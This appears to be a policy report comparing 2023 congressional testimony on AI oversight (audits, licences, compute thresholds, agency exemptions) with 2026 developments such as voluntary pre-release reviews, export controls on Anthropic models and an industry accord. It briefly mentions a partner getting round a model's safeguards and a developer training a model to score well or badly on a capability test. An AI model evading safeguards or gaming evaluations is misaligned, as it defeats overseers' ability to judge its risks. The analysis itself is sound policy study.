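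She also made a commercial argument for clear rules, which she said would show companies where they could safely experiment. When the large companies she had advised decided against using an AI system, she said, it was almost always because they could not predict what it would do or whether it would break the law. This argument supports her case better than RAND's, because a company that buys a discriminatory hiring tool may have to defend a lawsuit over it and so has a direct interest in having it tested.

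Chowdhury was less clear about whether ethical guidelines should be mandatory. When Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether they should be voluntary, Chowdhury said yes. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, took up the point, she began to make an exception for high-risk cases, but he interrupted her. "We don't do voluntary here in Congress," he said. She replied that American regulation depended on the context.

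### Hartzog's objection to half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that much of what other witnesses wanted would not be enough even if Congress required it. He testified to Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September, on the same panel as Brad Smith of Microsoft (Hartzog 2023, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). He considered audits, assessments and certifications important, but called them "half-measures" that could give lawmakers "the illusion that we've done enough", according to the legal news site Conventus Law. He said the same of ethical principles and transparency without legal protections, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

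Hartzog wrote *Against AI Half Measures* with Richards and other scholars whose research he drew on for his testimony. The essay explains the objection. Transparency does not by itself make anyone accountable. A person who learns that software rejected her application may still have no right to challenge the decision. Ethical principles are a poor substitute for law, since a company can abandon them when they become expensive. Reducing bias is necessary, but an unbiased system can still endanger vulnerable people. If face recognition worked equally well on everybody, a government could use it to identify everybody at a protest.

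Hartzog wanted Congress to decide what companies and governments must not do. In Boston University's *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, he says that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask "whether particular AI systems should exist at all". Venkatasubramanian had asked for guardrails in March, but he came close to Hartzog's position on software meant to read people's emotions from their faces. He told Peters that there was no science behind it and that most claims to do this were "completely bogus". If he was right, auditing an emotion-reading tool would waste money, and Congress could forbid employers to use one instead.

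Prohibitions are much harder to write for general models, because the same model may help a doctor write notes and a fraudster write emails. Congress can forbid the fraud, but forbidding the model would also take it away from the doctor. Hartzog's test is also awkward for his allies, because Alstott's assessor could have stopped a model's release, whereas Chowdhury's researchers could only publish their findings and hope somebody acted on them.

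### Exemptions for security agencies

Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey were the two civil-society participants in the national-security forum on 6 December. Patel directs work on liberty and national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Toomey is deputy director of the American Civil Liberties Union's National Security Project. Both told senators that the government was writing rules for its own use of AI and leaving out the agencies that could do the most harm with it.

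Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, identified three overlapping sets of exemptions:

- **By agency.** The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 did not apply to the intelligence agencies at all, and it excused the Defense Department from listing its uses of AI.
- **By information.** Other agencies had to publish such lists but could leave out sensitive law-enforcement and national-security material.
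- **By system.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 exempted "national security systems", which include all intelligence activities and classified systems. A separate memorandum was to deal with them.

OMB's draft guidance on the order repeated all three. It required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights and to reduce its risks, but these requirements did not apply to the exempt systems. For sensitive systems that remained covered, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they would seriously impede critical operations, and the public would not learn of the waiver.

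Toomey (2023), in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, called this a "two-tiered approach". His main example was the Automated Targeting System, which the Department of Homeland Security uses to judge whether travellers and others pose a threat. Its assessments can lead to long border detentions, searches and unexplained visa refusals. Its rules are secret, and the government has published no evidence that its predictions are accurate. Toomey feared that it relied on biased data, including terrorism watchlists, some of which disproportionately list Muslims.

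Patel had evidence that some security tools do not work. The department ran at least 12 programmes to monitor social media. In 2016 it found that refugees' posts had produced no clear links to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged as possible threats. Intelligence officials who checked visa applicants' accounts later concluded that the checks added "no value".

She also cited the Government Accountability Office on the FBI's face recognition. By 2019 the FBI had access to more than 640 million photographs. It had tested how often its system found a person who was in the database, but only in one scenario. It had not tested how often the system picked out the wrong person, reasoning that the system produced leads, not identifications. But a single search could return up to 50 candidates. If they were all different people, at least 49 would be the wrong person,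 and an agent would have to decide which to investigate. Wrong matches by police forces had already led to the arrest of innocent people, most of them Black.

Toomey wanted the president to apply OMB's safeguards to the security agencies immediately, and Congress to pass a law if he would not. Patel also asked for an independent overseer. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, could also oversee other security uses of AI, or Congress could create a new one. She wanted agencies to improve the procedures for people who challenge a decision, and a general privacy law that would restrict the government's use of data from private companies.

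Brandon Tseng, president of the defence contractor Shield AI, asked for nearly the opposite at the same forum. *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (Tseng, 2023) recommended "appropriate regulatory waivers for AI used for national security". Shield AI makes military drones and the software that flies them, so Tseng would have benefited from the waivers.

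There is a good case for some secrecy, because if an agency published exactly how it picked out suspicious travellers, a terrorist could learn what to avoid. That is a reason to withhold information from the public, but not to skip the tests. The FBI could have measured its false matches without publishing anything that would help a criminal, and an overseer with a security clearance could have read the results. Toomey accepted that some uses would need modified rules, as long as the government justified each exception. The present exemptions instead exclude whole agencies and categories of system before anyone has asked whether a particular safeguard would do any damage.

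Toomey also had support from the security establishment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny had served, had recommended that security agencies assess the risks of AI to free expression, equal protection and privacy, and tell the public more about the systems they used. Toomey said the agencies had ignored this advice. Miller noted that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had made commitments in 2023 on the responsible use of AI, but that these were voluntary.

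Matheny had spoken in March about preventing misuse by "surveillance states", chiefly China. He also wanted federal purchases of AI to require privacy protections, so he was not asking for the exemptions that Patel and Toomey opposed. But RAND's main proposals would have given the government more information about private companies, while Patel and Toomey wanted the public to have more information about the government. Congress could do both, but if it adopted only RAND's main proposals, the agencies would gain power over AI without new limits on how they used it.

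### Which harms should come first?

Peters ended the March hearing by asking each witness about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Givens would not predict when it might arrive. She said agencies that could not yet deal with AI's existing harms to people would be even less able to deal with the next generation. Venkatasubramanian said AGI did not keep him up at night. "The new tech is like the old tech, just supercharged," he said. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine-learning system, whether the system was simple or highly advanced.

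Chowdhury gave a similar answer in June when Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and emergency physician, mentioned the Terminator films. She thought such dangers were very far away, but said algorithms had already led to people being refused medical care or insurance, and had wrongly kept people of colour off kidney-transplant lists.

They argue for putting present harms first because those harms can be documented. In Michigan, investigators could count the false accusations, find the victims and trace the errors, which nobody could do for a pandemic that had not happened. Alarm about future catastrophes could also bring the government new powers without new duties, so Patel and Toomey's complaint is part of the same argument.

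But Congress can count only the harms it can see, and Patel and Toomey objected that outsiders could not measure what the secret programmes did. If members ranked problems by the number of proven victims, they would put a state benefits office ahead of the intelligence agencies, whose mistakes might be worse. Members therefore need disclosure from the agencies before they rank the problems.

Venkatasubramanian's claim about supercharged technology is also only partly right. His protections would apply just as well to a more powerful system for hiring or sentencing. But Michigan's system did harm because it failed at its task, and the state could at least compensate the victims afterwards. The model that RAND feared would do harm by doing exactly what a terrorist asked, so tests for accuracy and discrimination would not reveal the danger.

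Matheny answered Peters's question with "I do not know". He recommended measures that would be useful whether or not such systems were near, including standards with third-party tests or audits, better expertise among policymakers, and controls on where large amounts of computing hardware went. The first two could have helped the unemployed in Michigan, but hardware controls would not have.

Murdick was more willing to put social problems first. Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, told him that child hunger, gun violence and inequality were national-security problems too, and that Congress should deal with them before thinking about China. Murdick welcomed the question and said that obsessing about "a little gnat of a technology" was the wrong way to think. His programme included incident reports for harms that had already happened and an office to monitor possible future ones.

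### Agreement on the shared panels

Both groups wanted people outside a company to test its systems. In March, Matheny suggested that the government buy only AI that third-party audits had shown to meet safety standards. Venkatasubramanian gave similar advice on purchasing. In June, Murdick called Chowdhury's kind of auditing and red teaming "excellent". COSSA's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Advancing AI* named red teaming as a main recommendation of that hearing.

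They agreed less about what the tests were for. RAND wanted the largest models tested before release, while Givens wanted systems tested where people used them, and tested repeatedly, because the same tool can work in one place and fail in another. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed every system she described, since by Alstott's account no existing model had reached it. The groups would also have treated the results differently. Chowdhury objected to private red teaming, where the company decides what the public learns. If a hiring tool rejects women, other buyers should hear about it quickly, but publishing a test that got a model to help with biological weapons could show an attacker what to ask.

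On the March panel, Givens and Matheny both wanted NIST to do more. Givens praised its framework for managing AI risks and wanted it to develop better ways to measure bias. Matheny wanted it to build facilities for testing AI systems and to press for safety, security and privacy in international standards. Both proposals would have needed the agency's limited staff, and neither witness said which work should come first if Congress did not provide more staff.

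The witnesses agreed less on incident data. Murdick wanted reports of harm, and Chowdhury wanted shared collections of the flaws that outside testers found. Alstott's proposed safe harbour would have protected companies and agencies that disclosed their own problems, while Chowdhury wanted to protect outsiders who discovered problems a company would rather not disclose. A law could easily protect those companies and agencies without protecting the outsiders.

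## Licence, registration or independent test, and by which agency?

Most witnesses in 2023 wanted outsiders to test companies' AI models. They disagreed about what should happen when a model did badly, above all about whether the government could then stop its release. Zoe Lofgren, who preferred registration to a licence, told the House science committee's panel on 22 June that even the people who built large models did not fully understand them. She feared that Congress or the agencies would write bad rules for something that changed so quickly.

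Rumman Chowdhury worried that a heavy licensing system would stop college and high-school students from trying things out for fun. She suggested that a licence might be needed only at "a particular scale of impact", such as a certain number of users, according to the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

### Should Congress wait until it knows more?

Lofgren's caution makes most sense where a company can still correct a mistake, as it often can with a model on its own computers but not with one it has published. Congress could therefore have required companies to register models they offered only through an interface and to get permission before publishing one. Jason Matheny's complaint in April that companies shared large models too freely lends some support to this approach.

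Chowdhury's worry about students hardly applies to RAND's plan, since no student trains a model with 10^26 operations. Her own trigger for a licence, the number of users, fits the harms she knew best. Each new employer who buys a biased hiring tool adds more victims, so the number of users is a fair measure of the damage. But a single user could be enough to cause a pandemic. The number of users is also unknown until after release, so a licence that depended on it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. She did not say how many users would be enough or who would issue the licence.

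Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist on the same panel, gave another reason to wait. Asked about driverless buses, he said nobody could write a proper safety test until engineers knew how the machines failed. He thought driverless vehicles were perhaps 98 per cent safe and needed to be 99.999 per cent safe. Once the technology had matured, an auditor could compare it with human drivers. If they had an accident every 100,000 miles, a driverless vehicle would have to do at least as well before anyone considered using it.

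No pass mark existed for general models, but Matheny described a way to find one. Asked about AI in medicine, he recommended tests that compared a new system with current practice. An assessor could test for misuse in the same way, by comparing what people achieve with and without a model, as RAND was already doing for biological weapons. This would measure how much the model helped, but somebody would still have to make the political decision about how much extra help was too much.

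Gregory Allen offered senators a more hopeful precedent in September. He told Mitt Romney that electric light constantly caused fires and deaths when it was new, and that it became safer than candles because companies and government agencies worked on it over time. His example is a good argument for beginning before the standards are complete, but it comes from a technology whose engineers could learn from fires that each destroyed a limited number of buildings.

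### Alstott's licence and Murdick's

Jeff Alstott modelled his assessment on the Federal Aviation Administration's review of private rocket launches, which need the agency's permission. He was borrowing a licensing system, although he never used the word. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the responsible office must be able to decide that "we are not going to let that AI go out".

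In his slightly weaker written version, Alstott wrote that models the assessor found insufficiently safe "could be held", which could also describe a veto. Under a licence, the developer must wait for the government's approval before releasing a model, whereas under a veto it may release the model unless the government objects. The two work alike when the tests give a clear answer, but the immature tests of 2023 would often have given unclear ones. A model with unclear results would have stayed in the laboratory under a licence, but the developer could have released it under a veto.

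Dewey Murdick's licence would have applied to users, and he compared it to his driving licence. Anyone who wanted access to a certain type of model would first learn how to work with it, including when to believe it. He thought the government already knew how to run a system like this, which was not true of testing models for dangerous abilities.

Such a licence would help with careless use, such as an official accepting a wrong answer about a benefit claim. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, since people who intend harm could also get a licence. It would also depend on developers to turn away unlicensed users, which they can do through their own interfaces but not once people have downloaded the model. Chowdhury's objection would apply too, because her students would need the licence unless Congress limited it to a few dangerous models.

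### One model under five proposals

Training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 20,000 advanced chips would take a little under six months if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second. According to Alstott, no model as of September 2023 had been trained with even a third as many operations.

| Proposal | What the developer would owe | Who could block release |
|---|---|---|
| Alstott | A report on the cluster, cybersecurity and customer checks, if it owned the chips; protection of the model from theft; a risk assessment before training, tests during it and a review before release | The government, after an independent assessment |
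| Altman | A licence, safety tests and an independent audit, if the model was above the agency's threshold | The new licensing agency, which could also withdraw a licence |
| Lofgren's registration | A report to the government, and perhaps access for outside auditors | Nobody |
| Murdick | Incident reports after release; answers to inquiries about high-consequence uses; a check that users had licences | Nobody, unless Congress also licensed AI software |
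| Chowdhury | Access for independent researchers; a licence once enough people used the product | Nobody at first; later, whoever issued the licence |

The duties Alstott proposed would begin earliest. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company that owned them would have to report the cluster and check who the customer was before training started. Six months would then give the assessor time for several rounds of tests. Alstott only touched on one reason the early rounds are valuable when he said they would save money. An agency could refuse much more easily in the second month than at the final review, when the developer has paid for the whole training run. Refusing then would destroy a very large investment, so officials would be under great pressure to say yes.

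Sam Altman's proposal is harder to apply because he never gave a numerical threshold. He told one senator that licences were for systems approaching human ability across most intellectual work. A model this much larger than its predecessors might have needed one, but the agency would have had to decide.

Chowdhury's trigger might never apply to this model. If the developer sold access only to a dozen research laboratories, the model would have few users, but one dishonest laboratory employee could still do serious damage.

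Under the last three proposals, testers could not stop a release, so a bad result could have an effect only through publicity, lost customers or lawsuits. That can work for bias, since a company that had read an outside report on its hiring tool could hardly tell a court that it didn't know about the problem. It would work least well against the misuse that RAND most feared. If testers got usable instructions for a pathogen, they would have good reason to keep the details secret, and the public would have to take their word for the danger.

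### Which agency should decide?

Romney doubted that senators could write any of this. "We can barely use our smartphone," he said of himself and other 76-year-olds.

Romney was probably right that senators would not design the tests, just as they do not calculate the paths of rockets. But a law could name the models it covered, the harms that counted and the office that decided, and leave the rest to that office. Most of the policy would then depend on which office Congress chose and how far members trusted it. James Lankford made clear at the same hearing that he disliked giving officials flexibility. Romney's objection applies less to registration, which needs only a threshold, a list of facts to report and somewhere to send them.

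Alstott told Romney that the power could go to an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or the Department of Energy.

Altman wanted a new agency, and Allen and Murdick were willing to consider one. It would come closest to Romney's wish for one person in charge, and it could have a single purpose, which Alstott thought important. But it would start with no staff and would probably have to hire many people from the companies it was going to evaluate.

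Homeland Security already dealt with terrorism and attacks on infrastructure. Romney pointed out that the department already had so much to do that AI would give senators one more reason to criticise its secretary. Nobody that afternoon raised the further problem that the department would be judging the safety of other people's AI while its own security systems escaped the government's safeguards. Those systems included the secret traveller-screening system and the social-media monitoring that Patrick Toomey and Faiza Patel later complained about.

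Two Commerce Department offices could together have tested models and acted on the results. NIST, which Dario Amodei had wanted to oversee the tests, had expertise in measurement. The Bureau of Industry and Security could forbid exports, though it was short of staff and working software.

The Energy Department had what Alstott called "a lot of existing relevant authorities", some of the world's most powerful computers, and laboratories used to handling nuclear secrets. But it wanted to use AI in its own research, and a department that promotes a technology may be slow to restrict it. Congress had faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974.

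The remaining option was to rely on existing regulators, which Alstott thought could handle most AI apart from the catastrophic cases. If Congress had relied on them alone, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have had no regulator until someone used it in a car or a hospital.

### Testing by agreement

Congress did not give any of these bodies the power to stop a model. Instead, the Commerce Department got a testing office without that power, the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up after President Biden's executive order. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to similar reviews, according to The Decoder article *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to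 voluntarily submit models*.

These agreements show that leading companies will let government experts examine unreleased models without being legally required to, which was in doubt in 2023. They do not show what a company would do if the experts found something alarming in a model it still wanted to release on time. Meta, which had argued for open release in 2023, was not among the five companies.

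President Trump extended the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026. Under his executive order, developers may submit a model to the government and, if it qualifies as a "covered frontier model", give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and a still earlier one would have made the review compulsory. Section 3 rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits. The order gives the government no veto and sets no waiting period, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

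A model qualifies if it scores high enough on a classified test of its ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a process in which the agencies set the threshold and help developers choose the trusted partners, with no published criteria for choosing them. The emphasis on cyberattacks leaves a large gap, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology could fall below the threshold. Biological attacks had been RAND's main example in 2023.

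Officials finished the detailed framework in August. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge a voluntary system without knowing which models entered it and what happened to them. Lofgren had liked registration partly because it would let third parties check the models. Some secrecy about a cyber test is still reasonable, because a developer who knew its details could train a model to do well or badly on it.

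Regardless of the number of operations and chips, the developer in the example could choose whether to submit the model under Trump's order, and no official could use the order to delay the release.

OpenAI wanted more than this. In a paper published alongside the order, it asked for compulsory CAISI tests of the most powerful models before release, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A year earlier, Altman had told the Senate that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. The two positions are compatible if companies must take the test but are not bound by the result. The Decoder pointed out that compulsory reviews would also favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Senators had much the same suspicion about Altman's licences in 2023.

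### The models that companies and the government held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's hacking abilities too strong. The model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to strengthen their defences, and expanded access to about 200 in June.

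This is real evidence for voluntary restraint, because Anthropic gave up sales. But it was one company's decision about one model, and it does not show that a company would do the same if it were short of money or if a rival were about to release something equally powerful. Anthropic's sacrifice was also smaller than it looked, because the limited release brought it grateful customers and a good deal of attention.

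In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Within days, the government said that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round the safeguards. Trump had signed an order on 2 June that ruled out licences. On 12 June, the Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

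Anthropic disputed the flaw's seriousness but complied. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes both systems as offline for users worldwide. The department restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

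In 2023, Alstott said that no part of government had clear authority to stop a catastrophic release, and Murdick wanted somebody to list the existing powers and find out. The episode showed that the Bureau of Industry and Security, one of Alstott's four candidates, had a power that could cut off most of the world from a frontier model. That power concerns who receives a technology rather than what the technology can do, so it would not by itself keep a dangerous model from Americans. The department also used it after release, which worked only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the models, people abroad would have kept their copies.

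The freeze lasted less than three weeks, so a stop does not have to mean years of delay. Investors still complained that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Neither the government nor Anthropic described the technical changes that settled the matter, so another developer could not have learned from the case what it needed to prove.

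Witnesses in 2023 feared mainly that companies would capture the agency that licensed them. By 2026 there was also reason to fear that officials might use their control over releases against a company they disliked. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of this when Trump signed the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and a federal judge had later suspended the label. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed, so the export order against Anthropic was not necessarily a reprisal. Still, the danger is a good reason to put any such power into a statute, with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The export order, issued at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave Anthropic little of that protection.

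It also makes companies' voluntary cooperation harder to interpret. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" and said that this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default. The government had just taken a rival's models offline. A company that agrees to a request under those conditions may be acting responsibly or trying to avoid an order.

### The accord of September 2026

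On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. At the White House that day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president called it self-policing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

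Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team, then an independent auditor or evaluator, would check that the monitoring worked. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies would also meet to agree on standards.

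The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and its signatories accepted outside evaluation, which most of the witnesses had wanted. But the auditor has a narrower job than Alstott's assessor, who was to judge whether a model or its spread threatened national security. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Controls can pass that check even if they are too weak.

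The government does not appoint the auditor, and there is no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Companies may therefore choose evaluators and tests that suit them, and two favourable reports may not mean the same thing. The reports go to the company's own directors, whereas Chowdhury had wanted to open up companies' private testing of their models. If the developer in the example had signed the accord, its board would have to ensure that it fixed any problems the auditor found, but nobody outside the company could use the accord to delay the release until they were fixed.

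It is too early to know how well the companies will keep these promises. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. If Congress enacted the accord word for word, companies would have to use the auditors, but the government would still have no power to hold back a model that failed.

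## Compute thresholds and chip controls: do they catch the right systems?

Any licence, register or independent test that Congress chose would need a rule for which models it covered. The order of June 2026 selects models by a classified test of hacking ability, which officials can run only after a model exists. The RAND witnesses wanted to select them by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer plans before training begins. That makes a compute threshold simple to apply, but it does not measure what a model can do.

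### The arithmetic

Developers estimate the size of a training run from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. For each token, the chips perform about six operations per parameter, two to predict the next token and four to adjust the model afterwards. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The same model would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

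Matheny's written statement of 19 April gave a threshold of 10^27 bit operations. Developers in 2023 mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers. If each operation on such numbers counts as sixteen bit operations, the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 such operations. Matheny did not explain his unit, but this way of counting fits the chip export controls of October 2022, which rated a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of each operation.

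A more literal count would put the threshold much lower, near 4 × 10^24, because multiplying two 16-digit binary numbers by the schoolbook method takes 256 single-digit products. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. So GPT-4 was either well below Matheny's threshold or well above it, depending on how one counts. He avoided most of this ambiguity in June by switching to plain operations.

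The time a training run takes depends on the chips. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the maximum is a good result. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 chips in 2024. At 40 per cent, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

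| Cluster | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10^26 operations at 40 per cent use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | Matheny, April 2023 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 chips | Alstott, September 2023 | About 290 days |
| 100,000 chips | Executive order, October 2023 (10^20 operations a second) | About 29 days |

Alstott's two thresholds are consistent with each other. The smallest cluster he wanted owners to report would need most of a year to train a model above his security threshold, about as long as a developer would be willing to wait while competitors bought faster chips. Matheny's April figures are less consistent. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have needed about five years to reach even 6 × 10^25 operations, so his rule would have required reports on many computers that would never train a frontier model.

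The executive order required reports on computing clusters only if their theoretical maximum reached 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 2023-era chips. A company with 50,000 of these chips could have trained a model past 10^26 operations in two months without anyone having to report the cluster, though the developer would still have had to report the training run. The order therefore relied mainly on developers to report, whereas Alstott also wanted reports from the hardware's owner, which is often a different company.

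Both ways of measuring a cluster go out of date. A given number of chips provides more computing power as chips get faster. A count of operations depends on how many bits each operation involves, which the order did not specify, and chips perform operations with fewer bits much faster. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after those in the table, can do roughly 10^16 four-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them reach the order's threshold if four-bit operations count.

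### How closely the executive order followed the testimony

The reporting rules are in section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which the president signed on 30 October.

| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Executive order, section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act; Pentagon contracts | Federal contracts for customer checks; no statute named for reporting | None named | Defense Production Act; emergency economic powers for foreign cloud customers |
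| Threshold for training | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, for security duties | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Threshold for clusters | 1,000 AI chips | No separate number | 10,000 advanced chips | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast internal links |
| What companies report | Clusters, training runs, and models above 100 billion parameters | Clusters, training runs and models | Clusters | Planned and current training, security measures, who holds the model, red-team results; the location and power of clusters |
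| Cloud customer checks | All customers of the Pentagon's cloud providers, before they train large models | All customers of federal cloud providers, before they train large models | Anyone running a very large computation on a reported cluster | Foreign customers only |

The evidence of influence is strongest for the requirement to report training runs. Matheny had proposed using the Defense Production Act six months before the order and a threshold of 10^26 operations four months before it. The match is both close and unusual, because the Act is a Korean War statute about industrial production, and most people would not look there first for a rule on software.

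The number is weaker evidence than the statute because others were using it too. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. Two people could also easily have picked the number independently, since it is round and a little above the compute used to train the largest model of the time. Still, together with RAND's reported part in the drafting, the match is good evidence that RAND's advice shaped the reporting rules, though not that the hearings did.

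The evidence on clusters is only moderate. Both RAND witnesses wanted owners to report their clusters, and the order required this, but its reporting threshold was based on speed rather than the number of chips and was ten times higher than Alstott's.

The order's cloud rules are a poor match for Matheny's proposal. He wanted checks on all customers who planned to train large models, including Americans, but the order covered only foreign customers. That part clearly built on an earlier order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, which President Trump signed in January 2021, before any of the testimony.

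For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. None of the three statements included this lower threshold, which partly closed the gap that RAND's plan had left for small, specialised models.

### From the order to its revocation

The Commerce Department had to turn section 4.2 into regulations. In January 2024, the White House said the department was already using the Defense Production Act to make leading developers report information, including about their safety tests. The same month, the department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and owners of computing clusters, at thresholds similar to the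 order's. The department had finished neither rule when Trump returned to office.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The reporting rules had lasted less than fifteen months, mostly as drafts. Matheny's proposal to use the Defense Production Act did not need Congress, so the next president could undo the rules in a day. The revocation did not change the act, and a future president could demand the same reports if Congress keeps renewing the parts that expire, which are most of it.

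Compute thresholds remain in use elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. Some American states have also adopted thresholds.

In Washington, a voluntary capability test replaced a compute threshold in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service warned that the test could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the dangers.

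A capability test can catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but it gives no warning before the model exists. Three days after signing the order, Trump told security agencies to help companies improve data-centre security by sharing information and doing joint tests and research. Alstott had wanted the law to require owners of large clusters to secure them adequately. Neither of the June documents requires anyone to report a cluster or a planned training run.

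The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that a government collection of sensitive details about AI models would attract attackers. This is also a fair objection to section 4.2, because a file listing the location of each of the largest clusters and how its owner protected it would have been very useful to the foreign intelligence services that RAND feared.

### Few developers, few suppliers

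The best practical argument for a high threshold is that very few organisations can reach it. Zoe Lofgren said at the June 2023 hearing that the necessary computing power was so immense that "basically three very large private-sector entities" had it. Sam Altman had suggested to members of Congress that others might never catch up, and had told senators that such a small group was easier to watch.

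The chips also come from few suppliers. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen told a commission that advises Congress on China that, as of September 2022, two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, supplied 95 per cent of the Chinese market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. Matheny told the House members that about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips came from Taiwan. A government that doubted a company's report on its cluster could check it against the sales records of a few suppliers.

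The same concentration also endangers the United States. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, worried at that hearing about having "all of our eggs" in one basket while China threatened Taiwan. Matheny said losing Taiwan's output would be an economic catastrophe and recommended strengthening the island's defences to deter an invasion.

### Cheaper models

The main objection to compute thresholds is that reaching the same level of performance takes less computation over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months. If the trend has continued, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later.

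Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing four- to fivefold a year, and that xAI's Grok 3 had used several times 10^26 operations by February 2025. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models, including ordinary ones, while missing models that are as capable as those it once covered but were trained with less compute.

In 2023, Altman proposed lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. This would keep the level of danger roughly constant, but after a few years the threshold would no longer apply to only a few companies. A cluster of 10,000 chips can perform 4 × 10^24 operations in under two weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $6 million, which many companies and universities can afford.

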